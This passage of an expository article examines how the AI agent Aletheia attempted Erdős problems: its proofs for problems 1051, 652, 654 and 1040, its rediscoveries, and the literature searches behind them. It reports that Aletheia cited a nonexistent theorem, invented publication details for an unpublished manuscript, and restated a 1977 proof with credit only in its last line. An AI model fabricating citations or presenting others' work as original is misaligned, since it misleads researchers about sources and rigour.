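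Clearer prompts would have saved the graders time but probably wouldn't have produced many more solutions. If Aletheia had interpreted the 50 questions it misread as intended, it would presumably still have failed on nearly all of them, because most are hard problems. Without those 50 answers, the success rate would have been 13 out of 150 graded candidates, or just under 9% instead of 6.5%.

When a problem's published wording was wrong, a proof of the unintended version still had some use, because a suspiciously easy solution can help people find the error. Feng and colleagues planned to propose revised wording for the problems that the 50 answers addressed. When Epoch AI later built a benchmark from 68 Erdős conjectures, Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had newly translated into Lean.

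## The four solutions judged correct and new

Four of Aletheia's 13 meaningfully correct answers appeared to be new. Feng and colleagues credit it with fully solving problems 1051 and 652 and answering one question each from problems 654 and 1040. They also counted problem 935 until February 2026, when a reader pointed out an earlier use of the same construction. All four answers had flaws when they reached the mathematicians, who had to decide whether each argument still held.

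### The proof for problem 1051

Problem 1051 concerns the infinite sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + …, where a₁, a₂, a₃, … is an increasing sequence of positive integers. For the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, the sum is 1. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked in 1980 whether the sum must be irrational if the sequence grows fast enough. Their condition was that the lower limit of aₙ^(1/2ⁿ) is greater than 1, which means that for some c > 1, aₙ is at least c^(2ⁿ) for all large n.

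The sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …, where each number is the square of the one before, meets this condition. For this sequence, the sum in the problem is 2⁻⁶ + 2⁻¹² + 2⁻²⁴ + …, so in binary it has a 1 in places 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on, and 0 everywhere else. The binary digits of a rational number eventually repeat, and these never do, so the sum is irrational. But the problem covers every sequence that grows at least this quickly, including irregular ones that grow very fast for a stretch and then more slowly.

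In *Irrationality of rapidly converging series*, Barreto, Kang and colleagues (2026) trace the general method back at least to Fourier's proof that e is irrational. The number e is the sum of 1/0! + 1/1! + 1/2! + … If e were a fraction p/q, subtracting the terms up to 1/q! from e and multiplying the remainder by q! would give a positive whole number. But the leftover terms are too small for the result to reach 1, so e must be irrational.

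For problem 1051, Aletheia also assumes that the sum is rational and examines what is left after the first few terms. It first drops enough terms that all the remaining integers are at least 2. This changes the sum by a rational number, so it doesn't affect whether the sum is rational. Let b₁, b₂, … be the remaining integers and p/q the remaining sum. Let Pₙ = b₁b₂…bₙ, and let Rₙ be the tail of the sum starting from 1/(bₙbₙ₊₁).

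1. The tail can't be too small. Rₙ equals p/q minus the fractions 1/(bₖbₖ₊₁) for k < n, and all of their denominators divide Pₙ. So qPₙRₙ is a whole number. It is also positive, so it is at least 1, and Rₙ ≥ 1/(qPₙ).
2. The tail can't be too large either. Each integer exceeds the previous one by at least 1, so 1/(bₖbₖ₊₁) ≤ 1/bₖ − 1/bₖ₊₁. When we add these up from k = n, everything cancels except 1/bₙ, so Rₙ ≤ 1/bₙ.
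3. The sequence can't leap too far. Rₙ is 1/(bₙbₙ₊₁) plus the next tail, which is at most 1/bₙ₊₁ by step 2. Comparing this with step 1 gives bₙ₊₁ ≤ qPₙ(1 + 1/bₙ), which is at most 1.5qPₙ. Multiplying by Pₙ gives Pₙ₊₁ ≤ 1.5qPₙ².
4. The sequence therefore grows regularly. Apart from a constant factor, Pₙ can do no more than square itself at each step, and it follows that Pₙ^(1/2ⁿ) approaches a limit. Since bₙ = Pₙ/Pₙ₋₁, the numbers bₙ^(1/2ⁿ) also approach a limit, L, and the limit for Pₙ is L². The growth condition says that L > 1.
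5. For large n, bₙ is roughly L^(2ⁿ) and bₙ₊₁ is roughly L^(2·2ⁿ), so the tail is roughly 1/L^(3·2ⁿ). But Pₙ is only about L^(2·2ⁿ), and by step 1 the tail is at least 1/(qPₙ). Taking 2ⁿ-th roots gives L² ≥ L³, which is impossible if L > 1.

(The full proof makes "roughly" precise by working with a number slightly below L and then letting it approach L.)

Step 3 deals with the irregular sequences. The growth condition sets only a minimum, so it allows jumps of any size, but a rational sum would limit their size. Earlier results needed extra assumptions here. According to Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1051*, a page in a library of problem statements written in Lean, Erdős noted that the sum is irrational if every aₙ₊₁ is at least some fixed multiple of aₙ². A theorem of Hančl and Tijdeman also covers some cases, but it requires that certain terms not divide the product of earlier ones and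 limits the terms' relative sizes.

The mathematicians corrected one small error in the printed solution. In step 2, the output had < where only ≤ is true. The two sides are equal when neighbouring integers differ by 1, as in 1/(2·3) = 1/2 − 1/3. The rest of the proof works with ≤.

### Four graders against one

Aletheia produced that proof in a different run from the December sweep. Of the five mathematicians who graded the December version, four accepted it as correct apart from minor inaccuracies, and one marked it wrong. They disagreed about an important deduction that Aletheia had justified with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". The four thought this was standard enough to accept, but the fifth thought it wasn't rigorous enough. They debated it but couldn't agree, so for this problem only, Feng and colleagues printed the proof from the other run.

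Barreto and colleagues don't reproduce the disputed step in their paper, but they give a clue to it by mentioning that Aletheia's original output used rough estimates such as 1.7 < 2. The printed proof has no such estimate, so the December version probably reached the contradiction differently. If each tail is at most twice its first term, which is true when a sequence grows quickly and steadily, Step 1 gives bₙbₙ₊₁ ≤ 2qPₙ. Dividing by bₙ and multiplying by Pₙ turns this into Pₙ₊₁ ≤ 2qPₙPₙ₋₁, so log Pₙ₊₁ is at most the sum of the previous two logarithms plus a constant.

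The Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, … follow almost the same rule, which is a linear recurrence, and they grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The logarithms of the Pₙ can't grow much faster than that, whereas the growth condition requires them to keep up with 2ⁿ. To prove this, it is enough to show that they stay below some multiple of 1.7ⁿ. If two neighbouring terms do, so does the next, because 1.7 + 1 = 2.7 is less than 1.7² = 2.89. (Adding the constant to every term removes it from the rule.)

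If this was the disputed step, a specialist could have filled it in within minutes. The grading allowed for minor omissions, so accepting the answer seems reasonable. But the team also thought most highly of this result, and the dissenter wanted Aletheia to have written the step out.

The replacement came from a run done "for ablation purposes" on the problems with meaningfully correct answers. An ablation tests how well a system works with some of its parts removed. Feng and colleagues don't make clear whether the printed proof came from the full agent or from their comparison run of Deep Think alone. Either way, the rerun included the problem because Aletheia had apparently solved it already. If the fifth evaluator was right, the sweep itself produced 12 meaningfully correct answers instead of 13. The team says its log of raw outputs includes both versions, so other mathematicians could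 grade the December one.

### Problem 652 and the misquoted theorem

Aletheia's answer to problem 652 depended on a theorem that it had quoted incorrectly. The problem concerns n points in the plane and, for each point, the number of different distances from it to the others. A point's count is 1 if all the others lie on one circle around it. But two points can't both have very low counts. Every other point lies where a circle around one of them meets a circle around the other, and two circles meet in at most two places, so the product of the two counts must be at least about n/2.

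Bloom writes in *Erdős Problem #652* that Erdős originally guessed the third-lowest count must grow faster than √n. Elekes disproved this by showing that, for any fixed k, some arrangements of n points have a k-th lowest count of at most a constant times √n. The problem asks whether this constant, αₖ, must grow without limit as k increases.

Aletheia answered yes. Its argument goes as follows:

1. Take the k points with the lowest counts and draw every circle around each of them that passes through another of the n points. There are fewer than kαₖ√n circles.
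2. Each of the n − k remaining points lies on k of these circles, one around each centre. That makes at least k(n − k) incidences, which are pairs of a point and a circle passing through it.
3. A 1998 theorem of János Pach and Micha Sharir says that n points and C circles have at most a constant times n^(3/5)C^(4/5) + n + C incidences.
4. Putting in the number of circles and letting n grow shows that k is at most a constant times (kαₖ)^(4/5) + 1. So αₖ must grow at least as fast as k^(1/4).

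Aletheia's output cited "Theorem 2.1" of a 1992 paper by Pach and Sharir, but the team could find no such result. It also gave both exponents as 2/3 instead of 3/5 and 4/5. The 1998 theorem covers many kinds of curve, and its exponents depend on how many points are needed to determine a curve. Both are 2/3 for straight lines, which need two points, but they are 3/5 and 4/5 for circles, which need three.

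With the wrong exponents, the same calculation would show that αₖ grows at least as fast as √k, while the correct theorem gives only k^(1/4). Both grow without limit, so the answer to Erdős's question is yes either way. The checkers replaced the theorem and kept the rest of the argument. They also removed an unnecessary step in which Aletheia worked with αₖ + ε and let ε shrink to zero, even though n depended on ε.

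This answer cited a theorem that doesn't exist in that form, so a strict grader could have failed it. But a similar theorem is true and was strong enough for the argument. Skimming the argument would not have revealed this, so a specialist had to find the 1998 paper and redo the calculation. Aletheia's invented claim about the Galambos paper was a worse error, because no true theorem could have replaced it.

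The larger bound is also correct. In 2021, Mathialagan proved that among any k of the points, with k between 2 and n^(1/3), at least one has a count of at least a constant times √(kn). This immediately implies that αₖ grows at least as fast as √k. Bloom's site marks problem 652 as proved and credits Mathialagan's theorem, which GPT-5.2 Pro had also used to solve it. As of mid-February 2026, the entry had last been edited on 18 January and didn't mention Aletheia.

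Erdős posed the problem in 1997, and the theorem that Aletheia needed appeared only a year later. Feng and colleagues call the solution an immediate reduction to the existing literature. That seems fair, since there was little left to prove once someone noticed that the theorem applied.

### Points on two axes

Problem 654 is also about distances, this time among n points of which no four lie on a circle. A circle centered at one of the points can pass through at most three of the others, so every point has at least (n − 1)/3 different distances to the others. Erdős asked in 1997 whether some point must have nearly n different distances, meaning that their number divided by n approaches 1 as n grows. He admitted that this was "perhaps too optimistic".

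Aletheia found a simple counterexample with n = 4m points. Half of the points are on the y-axis at heights 3ᵏ and −3ᵏ, and the other half are on the x-axis at positions 2ʲ and −2ʲ, where k and j each run through the m whole numbers starting from 10. A point on the y-axis is equally far from 2ʲ and −2ʲ, so the 2m points on the x-axis give it only m different distances. The other 2m − 1 points on the y-axis add at most 2m − 1 more, for a total of at most 3m − 1, which is less than 3n/4. The same argument works for points on the x-axis.

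The last step is to check that no four of the points are on a circle. A circle crosses a straight line at most twice, so a circle through four of the points would contain two from each axis. By the intersecting chords theorem, the product of the two heights would then equal the product of the two positions on the x-axis. Apart from the sign, one product is a power of 3 and the other is a power of 2, so they can't be equal.

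The checkers found no error in this argument, but it includes a long lemma proving that distances along an axis are whole numbers and distances between the axes are irrational, so the two kinds never coincide. The lemma is unnecessary because the total is at most 3m − 1 whether or not any distances coincide. The exponents start at 10 only because of this lemma. Smaller exponents would allow a right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, in which the distance from (0, 3) to (4, 0) is a whole number.

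Feng and colleagues found it harder to decide what the counterexample had settled. In papers from 1987 and 1990, Erdős had also required that no three of the points lie on a line, and had asked only for a count somewhat larger than n/3. Aletheia's points all lie on two lines, so the counterexample doesn't apply to that version. Aletheia also gave an answer for the case with the extra condition, but it was wrong, and the team left it out. They therefore classified the result as a partial solution, even though it fully answers the question as stated on Bloom's site.

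This is more generous than their treatment of problem 75, where Aletheia got no credit because of a missing condition. They don't compare the two decisions. One difference is that Erdős's 1982 paper makes it very unlikely that he meant the easier version of problem 75. There is no comparable evidence for problem 654, and in 1997 he asked for many more distances than before, so he may have intended a new question.

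### The smallest area of a polynomial region

Problem 1040 comes from a 1958 paper by Erdős, Herzog and Piranian about polynomials of a complex variable. It concerns a closed, infinite set F of points in the plane and all polynomials (z − z₁)(z − z₂)…(z − zₙ) whose roots lie in F. Each polynomial has absolute value below 1 in some region around its roots. The quantity μ(F) is the infimum of the areas of these regions, the largest number that none of the areas falls below.

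The paper asked whether μ(F) depends only on the transfinite diameter of F, and whether μ(F) is always 0 when the transfinite diameter is 1 or more. The transfinite diameter, also called the logarithmic capacity, measures how widely many points of F can be spread out at once. It is the limit, as n grows, of the largest possible geometric mean of the distances between n points of F. It is r for a disc of radius r, and 0 for any closed, bounded set whose points can be listed one by one.

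Aletheia showed that the transfinite diameter doesn't determine μ(F), using two sets for which it is 0:

- F₁ consists of 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. All the roots then lie between 0 and 1. Any point inside the disc of radius 1/2 centred at 1/2 is less than 1 away from every root, so the polynomial is a product of factors smaller than 1 there. Its region therefore contains the disc, and μ(F₁) is at least π/4, or about 0.785.
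- F₂ consists of F₁ and a copy of it moved a distance R to the right, with R > 4. The polynomial z(z − R) has its two roots far apart. Close to either of them, the factor for the other is about R, so the product is below 1 only in two small spots. Their total area is at most 2π/(R² − 4), which is about 0.065 for R = 10.

Aletheia stated without proof or reference that sets like these have transfinite diameter 0. The checkers added a note that this essentially follows from a textbook result. They edited the rest lightly and found no earlier version of the example in the literature.

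The team removed Aletheia's answer to the question about sets of transfinite diameter 1 or more. Aletheia had applied a published result to every such set, but the result holds only for those that meet additional conditions. A grader giving the whole response a single mark would have had to fail it or overlook this error. The team instead classified the response as a "partial AI solution", which let them keep the correct half.

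Mathematicians have since gone further on both questions. Ghosh and Ramachandran (2026), in *A Note on the Erdős Minimal Area Problem*, cite the AI-assisted example and show that a capacity between 0 and 1 doesn't determine the smallest area either. They also use two clusters far apart. For capacity 1/2, one can take two intervals about 0.05 long that begin 10 units on either side of the origin. By their estimate, the smallest area is then at most 2π/10, or about 0.63. A disc of radius 1/2 has the same capacity, but its smallest area is at least π/4, or about 0.79, by the same argument as for F₁. Ghosh and Ramachandran describe such sets as "quite easy to construct", which fits the impression that Aletheia's example had been overlooked rather than hard to find.

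Their main theorem is that μ is 0 for every set with capacity above 1, however irregular. An earlier theorem applied only when the set's equilibrium measure, a natural way of spreading weight over the set, was not too concentrated near any point. For these sets, the smallest area for polynomials of degree n shrinks exponentially as n grows, at a rate that depends only on the capacity. When the capacity is exactly 1, the rate also depends on the set. The area shrinks like 1/n for the interval from −2 to 2, but only like 1/log n for a disc of radius 1. Mathematicians had already shown that μ is 0 for regions of capacity 1 with smooth boundaries. Ghosh and Ramachandran list the question as open for general sets of capacity 1, so part of problem 1040 was still unsolved in April 2026.

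### What the specialists thought of the results

The team's experts judged that none of the four solutions merits a research paper on its own, and that some are at the level of student exercises once one knows the existing literature. Feng and colleagues write that the right expert could easily have solved any of these problems, except possibly 1051. The proofs support this view. The counterexample for 654 needs only school geometry and the fact that powers of 2 and 3 differ, and a student of complex analysis could check the example for 1040 in an afternoon.

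The mathematicians cautiously describe the solution to problem 1051 as "slightly non-trivial" and of mild interest to other mathematicians. Earlier work had addressed closely related problems but had not fully settled this one. The proof uses the classical method of studying the tail of a series, and they found no earlier human argument that seemed to have directly inspired it.

### From problem 1051 to a general theorem

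Problem 1051 also led to the most further work. Barreto wrote a proof in Lean, so a computer has checked that the theorem is true. Asher pointed out the Lean proof to other Lean users on 31 January 2026, and Google DeepMind credits Aletheia with the solution and Barreto with its formalisation. The Lean proof doesn't settle the argument among the five graders, who disagreed about how much a written proof can leave for readers to fill in.

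Erdős and Graham had also asked what "the strongest theorem of this type" would be. Barreto and colleagues give an essentially complete answer for this series. Four of the five had worked on the Erdős sweep, and the fifth, Vjekoslav Kovač of the University of Zagreb, is thanked in its paper. Their theorem replaces the 2 in the growth condition with the golden ratio φ, about 1.618, the growth rate of the Fibonacci numbers. For a strictly increasing sequence, the sum is irrational whenever aₙ^(1/φⁿ) has no upper bound. The condition can't be relaxed much further, because for every number C > 1, some sequence has a rational sum even though aₙ^(1/φⁿ) approaches C.

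They prove the same kind of result for products of more than two consecutive terms. If each fraction is 1 divided by the product of d consecutive terms, the threshold is the positive number ψ that satisfies ψᵈ = ψᵈ⁻¹ + 1. It is about 1.466 when d = 3. The case d = 1, where the threshold is 2, was already known. In Sylvester's sequence 2, 3, 7, 43, 1,807, …, each term is 1 more than the product of all the earlier ones. The reciprocals add up to exactly 1, even though the sequence grows at the threshold rate for d = 1.

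The paper gives an unusually detailed account of who contributed what. Aletheia's theorem could be improved, because its estimates were rough and its proof needed only the inequality 1.7 < 2, which left a margin. The human authors lowered the threshold and extended the result to longer products. Deep Think then chose a further generalisation from many plausible ones, allowing the terms to have different exponents, and proved it together with Aletheia. The human authors found the counterexamples, used an idea from an old Erdős paper to weaken the assumptions again, and wrote the whole text themselves.

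They describe the start of the project less carefully. They write that Aletheia "autonomously narrowed" a large set of open problems to those it could solve. But most of the candidates it let through were wrong, and mathematicians had to find problem 1051 among them.

In the generalisation with exponents, the authors' threshold is the best possible when every exponent is 0 or 1, but it may not be when exponents are larger. For fractions of the form 1/(aₙaₙ₊₂²aₙ₊₃), they prove that the sum is irrational if the sequence outgrows a threshold of about 1.914. Their examples with rational sums grow at a rate of only about 1.345, which leaves the rates in between unresolved.

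## Searching the literature for earlier solutions

At one stage the team believed that Aletheia had found nine new solutions, but the number later fell to four. It was five when Feng and colleagues published in January 2026, and problem 935 was excluded soon afterwards. All five were excluded because older papers either already contained the solution or showed that Erdős had meant to ask something else, not because of mistakes in the mathematics.

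Searching the literature took more work than the team had expected. They call it the "lengthiest and most arduous step" of the project, more so than checking the proofs. To find an earlier solution, a searcher has to guess where it appeared and what its author called it. The earlier sources for Aletheia's answers included a doctoral thesis, a blog post, a test for school students, and a remark by two mathematicians who apparently didn't know that Erdős had asked the question.

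Finding a related paper may not settle whether a result is new. Epoch AI points out that a small change to a known method may solve a famously difficult problem, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

### How the team searched

The specialists searched for earlier versions of the proofs, and then the team circulated the solutions privately among outside experts before publication. When someone found an earlier solution, the team checked the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to see whether the agent had taken its answer from that solution.

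The count of new solutions fell after the team's own search, again after the outside experts saw the results, and again after the public did. Each group found something the previous one had missed, so the next might too. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their classification as "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

The number of meaningfully correct answers had also been "substantially higher" than 13 at first. Earlier solutions can't explain the drop, because the 13 include answers that match published work. Presumably the others turned out to address the wrong question. Old papers helped identify both earlier solutions and misstated questions. For problem 75, one 1982 paper contained both essentially the same proof as Aletheia's and the condition that Erdős later left out.

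Before publication, four results turned out not to be new, but the paper doesn't list them. Problems 397, 659 and 1089 were probably three of them. The team classes these three as independent rediscoveries, meaning that Aletheia worked out an answer and people later found that it already existed.

Some people working on Erdős problems now treat the literature search as a separate job. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a write-up of a Lean proof, credits Barreto with the original proofs and the user KoishiChan with the literature search.

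### Five answers that were already published

For five problems, Aletheia itself pointed to a published solution. The specialists still had to read the sources, because Aletheia made mistakes involving them.

Problem 705 is about unit distance graphs, whose vertices are points in the plane, with an edge between any two that are exactly 1 apart. Erdős asked whether three colours are always enough to give connected points different colours if the graph has no short cycles. Paul O'Donnell had shown in a 1999 doctoral thesis that they aren't. However long the shortest cycle has to be, some finite unit distance graph still needs four colours. Aletheia cited this result correctly.

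Problem 992 concerns how evenly numbers spread between 0 and 1 when you multiply each member of an increasing sequence of integers by a number α and keep only the part after the decimal point. The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all intervals, between how many of the first N results land in an interval and how many its length would predict. Erdős asked whether, for almost every α, the discrepancy is at most about √N, allowing an extra factor smaller than any fixed power of log N. The answer is no, because in 1994 István Berkes and Walter Philipp constructed a sequence for which the discrepancy keeps reaching a fixed multiple of √(N log N). Their paper's title mentions "trigonometric and Walsh series", which few people would connect with an Erdős problem. Aletheia cited the paper correctly but explained at needless length why it settled the question.

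Problem 591 concerns ω^(ω²), one of the ordinals, which describe the order of infinite lists. Suppose that the vertices of an infinite graph come in this order, with a red or blue edge between every two of them. The problem is whether there must be either a blue triangle or a set of vertices, also in an order of type ω^(ω²), with only red edges between them. Carl Darby and Rene Schipperus independently proved that there must. Darby never published his proof but recorded the result in a 1999 paper, and Schipperus published a stronger theorem in 2010. Aletheia applied that theorem and also claimed that the statement fails if the blue triangle is replaced by five vertices with only blue edges between them. The claim is true, but Aletheia's argument for it was invalid, so the team removed it.

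Problem 1105 asks how many colours one can use on the edges between n points without creating a cycle or path of a given length whose edges all have different colours. For triangles, the proposed formula gives about n colours. Juan Montellano-Ballesteros and Víctor Neumann-Lara had proved the formula for cycles in 2005, and Long-Tu Yuan had proved the one for paths in a 2021 manuscript, which Bloom's site already mentioned. Aletheia summarised both papers but invented publication details for Yuan's, which no journal had published. The error didn't affect the mathematics, but a reader would have wrongly assumed that a referee had checked Yuan's proof.

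The fifth case, problem 333, concerns sets of whole numbers with density zero, meaning that a set's share of the numbers up to N shrinks towards zero as N grows. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether, for every such set A, there is a set B such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B, and B has far fewer than √N members up to N. The answer is no, which follows from a theorem that Erdős himself had published with Donald Newman in 1977.

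They proved that for most sets of n numbers up to N, B needs at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. This is because the sums of a B with fewer than √N/2 members cover only a small part of the numbers up to N, so few sets of n numbers fit inside them. If B also has fewer than n/log N members, there are too few choices of B for their sums to contain most sets of n numbers. When n is about N^0.6, the set is sparse, but for large N it usually still needs a B with at least √N/2 members. Joining such sets at widely separated values of N gives a single infinite A for which no small B works.

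Aletheia restated the argument of the 1977 paper without mentioning Erdős or Newman, and then cited the paper in its last line. Without that line, its answer would have looked like an original proof. The team replaced the restated argument with a short citation.

### Problem 397 and a contest for school students

Write C(m) for the number of ways to choose m objects from 2m. These numbers are the central binomial coefficients, and the first four are 2, 6, 20 and 70. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for one product of them to equal another, if all the values of m are different. Aletheia answered that there are infinitely many, because for every k from 3 upwards:

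C(k) · C(2k − 2) · C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) · C(2k) · C(8k² − 8k + 1)

For k = 3, the claim is that C(3) · C(4) · C(50) equals C(2) · C(6) · C(49). Each C(x) is 2(2x − 1)/x times C(x − 1), so C(50) is 198/50, or 99/25, times C(49). The other factors multiply to 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right. Since 1,400 × 99/25 = 5,544, the two sides are equal.

In the general case, the same rule shows that C(k − 1) · C(2k) divided by C(k) · C(2k − 2) is 4 − 1/(2k − 1)². The third pair has to supply this factor. Since C(x)/C(x − 1) = 4 − 2/x, x must be 2(2k − 1)², which is 8k² − 8k + 2. Anyone who tries the first four terms will find the other two this way.

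Essentially the same question had appeared in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies it as Problem 3 on the first day. Feng and colleagues note with amusement that someone on a contest forum had called it "too easy". By the time people noticed the match, users of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had also announced a solution. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, which credits that solution to Somani, gives the same identity with *a* in place of *k* − 1. It also mentions an older question on the website MathOverflow, to which Elkies had replied with a different construction. It isn't clear whether Elkies's construction gives infinitely many solutions, though Bloom believes it can.

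Yet another answer is in a journal article, *Diophantine equations involving normalized binomial mid-coefficients*, by Yang, Togbé and Wu (2013). They studied the numbers C(m)/4ᵐ and found infinitely many equal products of them. One family of these equalities has four factors on each side. Its first member has m = 57, 68, 81 and 101 on one side and m = 58, 67, 80 and 102 on the other. Both lists add up to 307, so the powers of 4 cancel and the products of the ordinary central binomial coefficients C(m) are also equal. The sums match for every member of the family, so it answers Erdős and Graham's question. The article cites two other papers by Erdős, but not the one containing this question.

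### Problem 659 and a blog post

Erdős asked in 1997 whether one can place n points in the plane so that there are at most a constant times n/√log n different distances between them, but at least three among any four of the points. A square grid has few enough distances overall, but the four corners of a square have only two, the side and the diagonal.

Aletheia used a slanted grid instead. Its points are the positions reached from the origin by m steps of (1, 0) and k steps of (1/2, √7/2), where m and k are whole numbers, possibly negative. The solution takes the n points closest to the origin and has two parts:

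1. The points have few distances. The square of the distance between any two of them has the form m² + mk + 2k², which is always a whole number and is at most a constant times n. Many whole numbers, including 3, 5 and 6, never occur. A theorem that Paul Bernays proved in 1912 says that the number of values up to X is about a constant times X/√log X, which gives the required bound.
2. No four points have only two distances. Aletheia lists six shapes in which this can happen and rules out each one. Four of them contain an equilateral triangle, another is a square, and the last is a trapezoid formed by four corners of a regular pentagon.

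Comparing areas shows why the grid contains no squares or equilateral triangles. Any triangle with corners on the grid has an area that is a whole number times √7/4. An equilateral triangle's area is also √3/4 times the square of its side, which is a whole number on this grid, and the two values can't be equal. A square's area would have to be both a whole number and a whole-number multiple of √7/2, which is also impossible. Aletheia reached the same conclusion with complex numbers. The grid can't contain the trapezoid either, because the squares of the trapezoid's two distances have the irrational ratio (3 − √5)/2, while the ratio of squared distances on the grid is always rational.

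The specialists later found essentially the same result in a July 2014 post on Adam Sheffer's blog, in an argument by Sheffer and Ben Lund. The post doesn't discuss the trapezoid, so it isn't a full solution. The list of shapes is known to be easy to get wrong. The mathematician Peter Winkler set it as a puzzle, which ColinTheMathmo (2017) shared with readers in *The Four Points Puzzle*. *Four points* (2017) quotes Winkler's warning that "Nearly everyone misses at least one". Aletheia's list is complete, but its solution justifies the six shapes only by stating that they follow from elementary observations, so a careful checker would have to work them out again.

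The team classed Aletheia's answer as a rediscovery, even though Sheffer's blog post left a case open and Aletheia was arguably the first to solve the whole problem. The label seems right, because the missing case takes a single line on a grid like this one. The team searched the logs and found that Aletheia had not opened the post while producing its answer.

### Problem 1089 and the wrong half of a pair

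Problem 1089 concerns the smallest number g such that any g points in d-dimensional space have at least n different distances between them. Erdős asked in 1975 whether g/dⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit as d grows and n stays fixed.

For n = 2, the question is how many points can all be the same distance apart. The answer is three in the plane, four in ordinary space and d + 1 in d dimensions. One more point forces a second distance, so g is d + 2, and dividing by d gives a limit of 1. Aletheia showed that the limit is 1/(n − 1)! for every n ≥ 2 by bounding g above and below.

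The lower bound comes from lists of d + 1 digits in which n − 1 digits are 1 and the rest are 0. As points, these lists lie in a d-dimensional slice of (d + 1)-dimensional space. The distance between two of them depends only on how many 1s they have in the same places, so there are at most n − 1 different distances. For n = 3 and d = 1,000, this gives 500,500 points with at most two distances. For the upper bound, Aletheia relied on a 1983 theorem of Eiichi Bannai, Etsuko Bannai and Dennis Stanton, under which such a set can have at most 501,501 points. Dividing either number by 1,000² gives approximately 1/2, and the result gets closer to 1/2 as d grows.

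The 1983 paper is the sequel to one that Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai published in 1981, in the same journal and under the same title without the "II". A remark in the 1981 paper answers Erdős's question, though the Bannais seem not to have known that he had asked it. The team's specialists eventually found the remark. The logs contain many references to the 1983 paper, but they don't show Aletheia opening the 1981 one.

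Under the team's definition, the answer therefore counts as an independent rediscovery, but Feng and colleagues call it "a very likely case" of absorbed knowledge. They point out that the two papers have almost identical bibliographic details, and a model with such thorough knowledge of one was probably trained on the other. It may have recalled the result from the first paper but attributed it to the second.

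Aletheia may instead have worked out the limit itself. Given the 1983 theorem, it needed only the lists of 0s and 1s and a short calculation. A good graduate student who had read only the sequel could have done the same. The suspicion is reasonable, but "very likely" seems too strong because the logs fit both explanations equally well. Aletheia did credit the harder of the two bounds to the people who had proved it.

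### What a log scan can rule out

Scanning Aletheia's logs can reveal whether it opened a source and copied the argument. The logs show that it didn't do this with Sheffer's post for problem 659 or with the 1981 paper for problem 1089.

Aletheia could still have read a later page that repeated the idea without naming its source, or learned the result in training, before the log began. Feng and colleagues write that they "would not be able to detect" leakage from training. Even finding the earlier paper in the training data would show only that the model could have used it.

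Long logs are also hard to read. The team had trouble auditing the logs for problem 75 and never decided whether Google DeepMind's other model had rediscovered the 1982 argument or copied it.

Asking the model again and comparing the proofs can also help show whether it worked independently. When Guruswami and Gopalan put their question to GPT-5 Pro in a new session, it named Noga Alon's paper, which showed that the model could recall the source. The Erdős paper doesn't mention trying this for problem 1089. Problem 281, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, also turned out to have an earlier solution, but the AI's proof was different. A different proof is better evidence of independent work than a log with no sign of the earlier solution, because a model that recalls a result will often recall its proof too. Aletheia's answer to problem 659 covers a case that the blog post doesn't discuss,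 which is some evidence of independent work.

### Copying or coincidence

Feng and colleagues call it "subconscious plagiarism" when an AI reproduces, without credit, a result it absorbed in training. They consider this a new danger of AI-generated mathematics and a serious concern for academic research generally. Mathematicians who publish someone else's theorem can at least say what they had been reading, but it may be impossible to trace where a model's idea came from, and the person who publishes its answer may never have heard of the original author.

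In their experience, people now very rarely publish results that turn out to be already known, but this has happened repeatedly with AI answers to Erdős problems. They mention problem 1026 as another example, besides 333, 397 and 281. They offer a less troubling explanation for what looks suspicious, which is that the solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. They think it plausible that people also found the remaining AI solutions years ago and never bothered to publish them.

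The history of these problems gives that explanation considerable support. Erdős overlooked a consequence of his own theorem when he asked problem 333. The Bannais answered problem 1089 without knowing it. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it, as Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon explained in October 2025. Problem 397 had been answered at least twice by 2013, in a contest and in a journal, apparently without either group knowing that Erdős and Graham had asked it.

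Even if an answer is easy to find, a model may not have found it for itself. The thread about the Chinese contest had been online for 13 years when Aletheia and GPT-5.2 Pro produced the same identity, so both models could have learned from it. They could also have derived the identity separately, since the first four terms determine the rest. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of where either model got it.

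Many AI solutions also fall somewhere between copying and invention. Barreto, who had a part in GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 205, 401, 728 and 729, stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments. The solution to 205 resembles a rough argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted in the problem's discussion thread, and the other three seem to draw on work by Carl Pomerance. Mathematicians often build on each other's methods, and citing the source is normally enough. But a person who has only pasted a problem into a chatbot is unlikely to recognise the method, and so won't know that a citation is needed.

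Whether Aletheia copied its rediscoveries doesn't affect who gets the credit, because the team gives all of it to the original authors. The team keeps these answers in a separate class only because they seem to reveal more about Aletheia's abilities than looking up a paper does. Copying is a greater danger for the four solutions with no known source. The logs can be checked for a particular paper only after someone has found it, so a log scan offers the least protection when the literature search has missed an earlier solution.

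## Publication, rival solutions and the reclassification of February 2026

While the team was checking Aletheia's answers, others were trying AI systems on the same public list. By the time the paper came out on 29 January 2026, they had independently obtained five of the 13 meaningfully correct results, for problems 333, 397, 591, 652 and 659. Feng and colleagues had all five in December but had not yet published them.

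### Rival solutions

People on social media credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 333 and briefly thought it was the first Erdős problem an AI had solved entirely by itself. Feng and colleagues knew the problem had already been solved, because Aletheia had found the published answer. A user named KoishiChan explained this on the problem's page, in a reply they describe as their team's. They call the mistaken credit "an honest oversight".

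GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle then produced the same counterexample to problem 397 that Aletheia had found. While the team was writing its paper, GPT-5.2 Pro also solved problem 652, using a more recent theorem than Aletheia did. For problem 659, Grayzel wrote up a full solution based on a response from Gemini 3.0, which, like Aletheia, is a Google system. Feng and colleagues don't say who else obtained the result for problem 591.

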